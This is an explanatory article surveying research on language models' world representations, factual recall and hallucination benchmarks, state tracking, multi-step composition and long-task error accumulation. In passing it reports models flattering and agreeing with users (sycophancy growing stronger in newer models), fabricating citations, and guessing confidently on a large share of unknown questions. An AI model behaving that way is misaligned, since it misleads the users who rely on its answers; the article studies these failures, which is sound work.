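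In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The model was not given the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. A two-layer probe of its activations identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Editing the activations to change a disc on this internal board also changed the predicted moves.

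Linear probes did badly at first because they were trained to detect black and white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well when trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the result to seven language models. Chess gives similar results. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained a linear probe for each of the 64 squares, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports scores of 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 for reading the board from a chess model's activations this way.

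However, a model can represent the complete board without updating the previous one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even in an Othello model with one layer. Attention in that layer has access to the earlier moves but not to the boards computed after them, so the model must compute each board from the list of moves. The board and shuffle models differ from the language models in the boxes puzzle mainly in that they compute the whole state at every step, before being asked about any part of it.

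### What might make training favour one strategy

The models that compute the whole state had to use it constantly during training. In the shuffle experiment, each training example carried the penalty:

−Σ log p(sₜ | a₀, …, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the complete arrangement after shuffle t, so any mistake at any step counted against the model. The Othello model had to predict a move at every turn. It wasn't trained to report the board, but the legal moves depend on discs all over the board.

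Predicting ordinary text rarely requires this. The sentence after "Remove the jar from Box 2" is unlikely to depend on what is in Box 5, so tracking Box 5 does little to improve the prediction. A model also processes a story before any question about it appears. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this favors storing addresses next to useful facts, because the same addresses can help answer many different questions.

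Wording may matter as well. "Put the watch into Box 1" names both the object and the box, so a model can often find the answer by looking for mentions of Box 1. Shuffles don't name the objects they move, so the model has to combine the shuffles. Tang and colleagues suspect that this difference is the main reason their results differ from those of the shuffle experiment. It probably isn't the only reason, because the swap that Oh and Demberg studied doesn't name the rabbit or the sock either, and the models still didn't work out the result until the question. But a single swap requires only one redirection, which is much easier than combining a hundred shuffles.

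A transformer's limited depth doesn't explain why models gather facts at the end on short puzzles, since a small transformer can learn to combine 100 updates. This strategy therefore seems to come at least partly from training. The evidence is indirect, because the shuffle and boxes experiments differ in their models, wording and training as well as in how often the model has to report the state. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same box stories, one to answer a question at the end and the other to list the full contents of every box after each sentence.

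Further training on a different task may only strengthen the strategy a model already uses. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied models that got better at a version of the boxes task in which nothing is moved, after fine-tuning on mathematics. These models used essentially the same circuit as the original, and most of the improvement came from handling information about position better.

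## Tests of factual recall across model generations

Researchers can read the activations of open models, but with most commercial models they can only ask questions and count the mistakes. These tests clearly show that newer models remember more facts. Guessing has declined much less steadily, and some of the most knowledgeable models still give a wrong answer instead of abstaining on most of the questions they don't answer correctly.

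### From popular myths to obscure facts

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released the TruthfulQA test in 2021. Many of its 817 questions have a popular false answer, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they were better at reproducing the myths in their training text. The scores are low partly because the team discarded many questions that GPT-3 got right. The test counts "no comment" as truthful, so a model that never answers gets a perfect score for truthfulness.

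Popular myths appear often in training text, so TruthfulQA is a poor test of how models handle rare facts. SimpleQA, the set of short questions Kalai and colleagues used for their grading experiment, covers more obscure facts. Each question has a single correct answer, and a grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got about 38% right when OpenAI released the test in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro got 71% in February 2026.

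The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a more specialised test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The models being tested have to answer from memory, without search or other tools.

The test's *net score* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point per error. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

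hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

### How accuracy and the hallucination rate can diverge

In April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which for GPT-5.5 were 43% of the total. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions, and abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 6%.

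Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%. Its net score of 26 on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard implies that it answered about 46% of the questions correctly and about 20% incorrectly. By that estimate, GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly but had a lower net score, 20, because it guessed far more often.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30. Its rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. If its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions on which the first abstained, and nothing else changes, the rate becomes 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. The table therefore also gives the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, which is 20% for both models in this example.

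| Date | Model | Test version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | about 54% | 88% | about 41% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | about 37% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | about 55% | 50% | about 22% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | about 46% | 36% | about 20% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | about 73% | about 24% |
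| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | at least 45% | 4.2% | at most 2.3% |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracies, rates and net scores, so rounding could shift them by a few points. The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the Fable 5.1 figures come from a later copy of the leaderboard.

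The last two rows use version 1.1 of the test, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company cut the test to 3,000 questions for this version, removing those that had become too easy and adding new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so Fable 5.2's higher accuracy very probably reflects a real gain in knowledge.

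*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, had the lowest hallucination rate (4.2%) among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon also has a rate of about 4%, while Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy and net score but has a rate more than ten times as high. Carbon is not among the top three models by net score, which implies that its accuracy is below about 66%. It seems to keep its rate low by declining to answer a large share of questions, including some that Fable 5.2 gets right.

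Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 1 point, Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of 9, it would score about −29 on a scale where answering everything correctly earns 100, and Carbon would score at least 24. These scores assume that both models would give the same answers under the larger penalty, but Kalai and colleagues found that models abstain somewhat more when the instructions state a larger penalty.

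### Whether size and newness help

The best net score on version 1 of the test rose from 4.8 at launch to 33 in April 2026 and 44 by autumn. Bigger models also tend to know more. At launch, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that this might be due to its size, which Elon Musk had given as 3 trillion parameters. But Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%.

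MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the autumn leaderboard, at 1%. It must have abstained, or given a partial answer, on 99% of the questions it didn't get right. This is a good result if the aim is to avoid false statements, but a model with about a billion weights can store comparatively few facts, so it would be a poor reference work.

Among large models, the rate varies too much for size to explain it. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), a personal blog post that repeats Artificial Analysis' figures, compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and a rate of 94%, with GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion and a rate of 28%. The post attributes the difference to size, arguing that huge models never learned to say "I don't know". The comparison doesn't support this, because the models come from different developers and also differ in their data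 and post-training.

Newer models don't always guess less either. The Decoder noted that Gemini 3 Pro was much more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the same rate, 88%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 both had a rate of 36%. Sometimes the rate fell sharply in one release. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at its highest reasoning effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, though its accuracy rose only modestly.

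The change in OpenAI's models is the best evidence here that training affects guessing separately from knowledge. If Astra knew only slightly more than its predecessor, added knowledge can't account for most of a 41-point drop. Post-training that rewards abstention is a likely cause, because such rewards had the same effect in the experiments on small models. But OpenAI may have changed several things at once. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) cautions that a model's release date varies along with its size and training recipe, so comparisons between generations can't isolate any one of them.

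For a time, hallucination seemed to be getting worse in models that write out their reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, its test of facts about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, because it made more claims overall. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's results give a hallucination rate of about 97% by Artificial Analysis' definition, compared with about 25% for the later GPT-5-mini.

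Models get each AA-Omniscience question once, with no documents, so these totals don't distinguish facts a model never learned from facts it learned but failed to use.

### Questions that a model should decline

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that a better-informed model could give. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions that a model shouldn't expect to be able to answer. They divided them equally into four groups:

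- questions about invented people or things
- questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff
- questions about true but extremely obscure facts
- questions about a detail missing from a document in the prompt

They classed each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, a confident right answer or a confident wrong one. Their first score is the share of replies that are abstentions or hedged answers. The second is the share that are not confident wrong answers. The third measures how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it answers.

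The average of these scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on a control task where the document did contain the answer, so poor reading can't explain the spread. Models that abstained more weren't reliably better calibrated on the questions they answered, although 14 models are too few to settle this.

A confident right answer about an obscure fact lowers the first score as much as a confident wrong one, and a model that refuses every question gets full marks on the first two scores. Şenol and colleagues excluded any reply for which the model had used written reasoning. This makes the comparison between models more uniform, but the results may not apply to the many current assistants that reason before they answer.

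### Failures that newer models no longer show

Some well-known failures of language models have almost disappeared. Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague chose 50 widely cited behaviours that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the prompts from the original papers to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, as Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*. One prompt asks how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry", a question that even strong models used to get wrong.

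Almost half of the behaviours had practically vanished from newer models, on average about 16 months after a paper first described them. Reasoning too long about simple arithmetic lasted only a month and a half, while stereotypically describing Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The 16-month average probably covers only the behaviours that vanished, because about 60% were still noticeable two years after publication. Three behaviours had become stronger, including *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

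In Queen's study, the newest models hardly ever invented references to works that don't exist, but in Naboulsi's fake-citation study, post-trained open models fabricated a citation in more than half of their answers about obscure works. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Naboulsi tested only open models, mostly on questions with obscure sources or none, while Queen's study repeats prompts that made earlier models fail.

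Repeating the original prompts keeps the comparison fair over time but makes the improvement harder to interpret. Web pages that discuss a famous failure often print the prompt with the right answer. A newer model may count the letters in "strawberry" correctly because it is better at spelling, or because its training data included the answer. New prompts of the same kind would help distinguish these explanations.

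### Published results about old models

Most published evaluations describe models that are more than a year old. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compare language models. The median age of the newest model in each was 474 days, or nearly 16 months. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had a known successor, 97% appeared after that successor's release.

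Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. Gabashvili looked at journal articles published after the release of a successor to the model they tested. Of those with traceable dates, about 81% were already out of date when the journal received them. The sample leans towards health research, so the delay may differ in other fields.

An old result isn't necessarily wrong, and Gabashvili does not treat a successor's release as evidence that it is. But a single release can make a large difference to hallucination, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. A rate of 92% from a paper about its predecessor would be a poor guide to the newer model. Other behaviours, such as sycophancy, may have grown worse since researchers last measured them.

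Parikh's remedy is to run the same small set of prompts on every new release, which costs at most a few dollars per model. Because the prompts are public, anyone can repeat the test, but the prompts can also end up in later training data. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it can raise a model's score without making the model more reliable on other questions.

Artificial Analysis limits the risk of models training on its questions by keeping most of them private. For version 1.1, it removed all 600 of the original questions it had published, then released a new public set. At launch, the average difference between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions was 0.2 points. Since the new public questions had been private until then, this mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If a model later does much better on the public set, it has probably trained on those questions.

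### From short answers to long ones

All these tests measure recall of one fact at a time, but people often ask for a biography or a summary of the law, which may contain dozens of claims. Even a low error rate can then matter. If an answer made 30 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, it would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one falsehood.

A model's errors aren't independent, because one invented detail can lead to others that fit it. But a model writing freely can also leave out details it would get wrong if asked directly. Its error rate in long answers may therefore be higher or lower than its rate on short questions, which is why newer tests such as HalluHard check the individual claims in longer replies.

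## Tests of object tracking and multi-step reasoning in released models

Most tasks require more than recalling single facts. A model may also have to update facts as things change, or combine several to reach an answer. Tests of these abilities usually supply the facts in the prompt or check first that the model knows them, so missing information can't explain most of the errors. Released models now do well on many of these tests when they can write out their steps, but much worse when they have to answer immediately.

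### The boxes benchmark

The seven-box puzzle comes from Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). They designed it after finding a flaw in an earlier study, in which a probe seemed to recover the contents of about 75% of the beakers in a chemistry puzzle from a model's activations. Most of those beakers hadn't changed since the opening description. Many others ended up empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right only 3.1% of the time on the beakers where neither shortcut worked.

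The boxes puzzle has no instruction that empties a box, and it moves objects at random, so a model can't guess a box's contents from what usually happens to eggs or flour. Each of the 2,200 scenarios applies 12 operations. To get credit, the model has to name everything in a box and nothing else.

Kim and Schuster tested whether models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 families could track the contents of boxes as a text described changes to them. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that picked objects at random from the sentences mentioning the box. GPT-3.5 was still right more than 25% of the time after seven operations on the same box. The Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the opening description. But when Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5, a similar model pretrained mainly on text, it learned to do some tracking, so the architecture didn't prevent tracking.

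Guo and colleagues later measured 47.3% accuracy on 600 of these puzzles. About a quarter of the wrong answers exactly matched what the box had held earlier.

The boxes puzzle may understate how well models follow ordinary stories, so a low score on it doesn't mean a model will lose track of the characters in a novel. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* found that even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well on more natural narratives. People made many mistakes on the same task. However, a natural story gives a model more chances to guess correctly without tracking anything.

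### Tracking with and without written steps

Written reasoning was already helping models track swapped objects in 2022. According to *WMIP* (2026), three models from that year scored near chance without it and between 53% and 85% when they wrote out their steps. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) uses a task in which three people standing in a line swap places up to ten times. The model then says whether one person is to the left or right of another, so guessing scores about 50%. Without written reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 95% before any swaps to 54% after one. With it, accuracy was 85% after one swap but only 56% after two. GPT-4o scored at least 96% after one to ten swaps, whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning. The researchers extracted the answer from whatever the model wrote, so GPT-4o may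 have written out some steps without being asked.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, controlled this more strictly. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model must give their final arrangement after 2 to 24 swaps. In one condition it writes the full arrangement after every swap, and in the other it must give only the answer. Guessing is right 4% of the time.

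| Model | Answer only, 2 swaps | Answer only, 4 or more swaps | Written steps, 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 4% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 5% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 5% | 98% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% | 4% | 99.7% |

Each model has the same weights in every column, so the failures in the middle column come from too little computation at answer time. Much smaller transformers have learned to combine a hundred shuffles when trained on them directly, so a lack of layers probably isn't the whole reason for these failures.

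Newer models show the same pattern on longer sequences. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how many swaps of four objects a model could follow before it usually failed. It tested 13 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped 12 of them, and with it on, the median model could follow 4.6 times as many swaps. When it had to answer immediately, Gemma 4 26B located a moved object every time after one swap and 88–94% of the time after two, but only 40–75% of the time after three or four. It could still report what the last swap was, so it had read the instruction correctly but failed to work out its effect.

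Written reasoning doesn't help with every kind of tracking. Dai and Fan also asked 205 models to count identical items in a row, such as a long string of the letter "a" separated by commas. The median model lost count at about 50 items and the best at 627. Across 77 models tested with and without reasoning, the median was the same, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan argue that a note such as "30 so far" helps only if the model can find the thirtieth item again, and identical items have nothing to mark the place. In a list of swaps, each line can serve as a marker. Even then, the commercial models in StateBench did no better than chance on the hardest puzzles once the inputs were long enough.

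### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, which measures how often a model gets a combined question wrong when it answers both parts correctly on their own. They used questions such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born.

The gap was about 40% for GPT-3 models of every size. Larger models recalled more facts and so answered more of the combined questions, but they were no better at combining the facts they recalled. Prompting the model to write out and answer the simpler questions first narrowed the gap. Press and colleagues also found that models were more likely to combine two facts correctly when they were more confident of each one.

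*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap is still large in much newer open models. It used questions built from chains of facts in Wikidata, such as the year the director of *Jaws* was born, and excluded chains with an obvious shortcut. Written reasoning was turned off, and only questions for which a model knew every fact were counted. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37–64% of the two-fact questions correctly, a gap of 36–63%. With four or more facts, they answered at most 12% correctly.

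The same models answered every two-fact question correctly when the prompt contained the facts, even with invented names and 16 other chains added as distractions. They got at least 94% of three-fact questions right. These models can therefore combine two facts without writing out the steps, but they struggle to do so from memory. This fits the finding from small networks that a model may store a fact in layers where it can use the fact to answer a direct question but not to take the second step of a longer one.

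Models sometimes fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. The researchers also gave models a list of links among 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two links from a given start. The models named a direct neighbor correctly 99–100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9–40% of the time. The two-link task is harder than following a chain of facts because each point has several neighbors, and the model has to rule out points that are also directly linked to the start.

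### How far unwritten reasoning has improved

The best evidence of progress in commercial models comes from Ryan Greenblatt's post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. One of its questions is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Greenblatt chose questions that a model was unlikely to get right by guessing the most common answer or by having memorised a link between the first fact and the answer.

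GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions and 3.9% of the three-fact questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. Every model scored at or near chance on the four-fact questions. These percentages count all the questions, including any that required a fact the model couldn't recall, so they aren't compositionality gaps.

The two higher scores depended on adding meaningless text to the prompt. Greenblatt added the numbers 1 to 300 after the question, which raised Gemini's score on three-fact questions from 18% to 34%. The numbers contain no information about the answer, so the improvement must come from the extra computation. But this only lets the model do more work in parallel, because it can't write down an intermediate answer and continue from it. That may be why it still couldn't answer four-fact questions.

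Users can't turn off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong. The model may occasionally have reasoned without the software reporting it, which would have raised its scores. The unusual format may also have lowered them.

The post also tests a prediction from the researcher Leo Gao, who suggested in 2023 that models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. He proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 tries. Gao's harder question adds the number of faces on a cube to Euler's age and asks for the element with that atomic number, which is lead. Gemini got this right about 80% of the time with the added counting, while Opus 4.5 never did. A model can answer the easier question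 by looking up both numbers at once and then adding them, but the harder question requires it to finish the sum before it can look up the element.

Smaller models can fail to combine two facts from a prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said who else was born in the same year as each of them, and asked when one of these other people was born. The models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the year directly. On the two-step version, none of them reliably beat guessing, although the transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. DeepSeek and Kimi were perfect at combining two facts in a prompt, so the ability evidently emerges with more training, larger networks or both.

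A model's ability to combine facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one from pretraining, so they could use invented facts in at least some questions. A fact from pretraining has probably appeared in many more contexts, which could let the model use it in more than one role.

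### The same facts with different post-training

A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, so some of the compositionality gap may come from facts the model does not reliably know. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a fact as known only if the model answered correctly when the question was worded in several ways. They also required a correct answer to each part of the question on its own. The test covers dates and the order of events, such as whether the telephone or powered flight came first.

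Three models with different post-training knew the facts about equally well, at 88–90%. On questions that combine two facts, their failure rates were:

- 0% for Qwen3-8B, which had reinforcement learning with rewards for verified answers
- 12% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on human preferences
- 47% for DeepHermes-3, which imitated written examples of reasoning

These percentages come from very small samples (0 failures out of 17 questions, 3 out of 25 and 9 out of 19), so the difference between the two Qwen models could easily be chance. DeepHermes clearly did worse, but it is built on Llama 3 rather than Qwen, so its pretraining may be the reason.

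Yu and colleagues also trained several versions of one model, which is better evidence. Reinforcement learning on questions that combine facts reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's failures on four-fact questions by 45 to 62 percentage points, while its knowledge of the separate facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. Training it to imitate worked solutions, with the same data and computing budget, helped much less. Post-training can therefore improve composition without adding facts, so these failures come at least partly from training. The improvement carried over only weakly to chains of facts longer than those in the training data, much as in the experiments with small networks.

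Turning on written reasoning also cut the failure rate by a factor of three to five, so better training and more computation at answer time can both reduce the same kind of failure.

### How small errors add up

If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a model that gets each step right with probability p has a pⁿ chance of completing n steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so an improvement that barely changes the score on a short test can let a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate.

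In Xin's results, for example, Llama 3.1 8B solved 42% of the 24-swap puzzles with written steps, which corresponds to about 96.5% accuracy per swap. Qwen3 14B solved 99.7%, or about 99.99% per swap. The two models would score almost equally well on a test of single swaps.

Checking for errors can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing 100 steps correctly if a check catches 90% of its errors and it redoes those steps. If the check catches only half, the chance is about 60%. A separate program can often catch far more than half, but a model that rereads its own work may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

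Models don't necessarily check their written steps at all. Xin replaced one arrangement in a model's steps with a wrong one and let the model continue. Qwen3 14B carried on from the wrong arrangement at least 97% of the time, and no model returned to the right one in more than 6% of cases. The prompt asked for a rigid format, and Xin turned off Qwen's longer reasoning mode, so this isn't a fair test of models trained to revisit their work.

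Errors may not be independent either, so a calculation with pⁿ is only a starting point. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary models made more mistakes when their earlier output contained mistakes, while reasoning models mostly avoided this.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets complicated enough. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models had to list every move.

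On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which reasoning models failed completely, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about five in a river-crossing puzzle, which suggests that familiarity with the puzzle mattered as well as the length of the solution.

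Alex Lawsen replied within days and listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He later described the reply as partly a joke and acknowledged mistakes in it, but two of its objections were important.

**Output limits.** A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to list the solution for at most 12 discs, or fewer if reasoning uses too many of the tokens. No model could have listed the solution for 15 discs, but accuracy had already collapsed by about 10, where the full list would still fit.

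**Unsolvable puzzles.** In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a boat under restrictions on who may be left together. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's team included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures. The objection that these cases shouldn't count is correct, but it doesn't explain why the models also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

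Lawsen also asked models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they did so correctly. This shows that they knew the procedure, which appears in many programming textbooks, but not that they could carry it out themselves.

Accumulating errors explain part of the collapse. With 99.9% reliability per move and no corrections, a model would solve 7 discs 88% of the time, 10 discs 36% of the time and 12 discs 2% of the time. The number of moves doubles with each disc, so constant reliability per move can look like a sudden loss of ability. Accumulating errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

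Two later reruns by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues help separate the causes of these failures. When models solved the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit, they still had trouble at around eight discs. On river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, models could handle more than 100 pairs.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave a small model the current arrangement and the procedure, asked for one move, and repeated the request until one answer led the others by a set margin. Without this repetition, the model would have needed to make fewer than one error in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of success. People divided up the task and ordinary software kept track of the discs, so the credit belongs to the whole system. But the result shows that a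 model doesn't need to be nearly perfect at each step to complete a very long task.

Apple's team found a real weakness in how the models of early 2025 carried out long procedures, but their results don't support the broader conclusion that the models' reasoning was an illusion.

### Changing the numbers in a school problem

Some of the same Apple researchers had published *GSM-Symbolic* in October 2024. They turned 100 school mathematics problems from a popular test into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They argued that a model's score should stay the same if it had learned the method. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of versions to another.

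Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that much of this variation would be expected by chance. A model that gets 80% of problems right will have scores with a standard deviation of about 4 points on sets of 100 problems, even if its ability never changes. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. The strongest models' scores dropped very little, with GPT-4o losing less than half a point.

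Another experiment in the paper, which added irrelevant details to math problems, is harder to dismiss. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview and by more than 65 for one small model, drops too large to be explained by chance.

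The models could do the arithmetic, so the error was in choosing which numbers to use. School problems seldom mention a number that the solution doesn't use, and a model trained on thousands of them may learn to use every number in a problem. If so, this is a limit of training, and training on problems with irrelevant details should reduce it. The figures are for models from 2024, and nearly half of the well-known failures in Owen Queen's study had almost disappeared in later models.

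### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which also tests several versions of each question. It has 544 easy prompts in groups of four. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

The top five models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted only the groups of related prompts in which a model succeeded consistently, on repeated tries and on all versions, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon, according to Rojas's *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026). The weakest of the 18 models succeeded consistently on less than a fifth of the groups.

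When one correct answer in four tries was enough, the top five models scored 100%. They could therefore answer these questions, but not consistently, so missing information or an inadequate architecture probably doesn't explain most of their errors on this test.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Most of the errors also have little to do with tracking or combining facts, since visual perception accounted for 73% of them. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols.

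### How the same models can prove theorems

Kelly and colleagues contrast these slips with AI's achievements in mathematics in 2026, which include computer-checked work on the generalized Riemann hypothesis and on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. These proofs combine far more steps than any puzzle about boxes and settle questions whose answers weren't in any training data, so they are strong evidence against the view that language models can't do compositional reasoning at all.

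The difference comes largely from checking. AI systems write many of these proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step. If a step is wrong, the program rejects it and the model tries again. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right only once in 20 tries. With a perfect checker, it needs about 20,000 step attempts to finish the proof, which then contains no errors. Without a checker, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all 1,000 correctly in about one of every 23,000 attempts at the whole proof.

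*AutoformBench* (2026) tests models on writing advanced mathematics in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each made 216 runs with a full set of tools, and in every run the model called the program that builds and checks the code. GPT-5.6 Sol called it about 24 times per run on average, and Gemini about 88 times. Both models also searched Lean's library of existing results and tried out pieces of code.

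According to the Live Science article *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for a single agent. The exam measures how often a model succeeds on every attempt, but a proof needs only one success and doesn't include the failed attempts.

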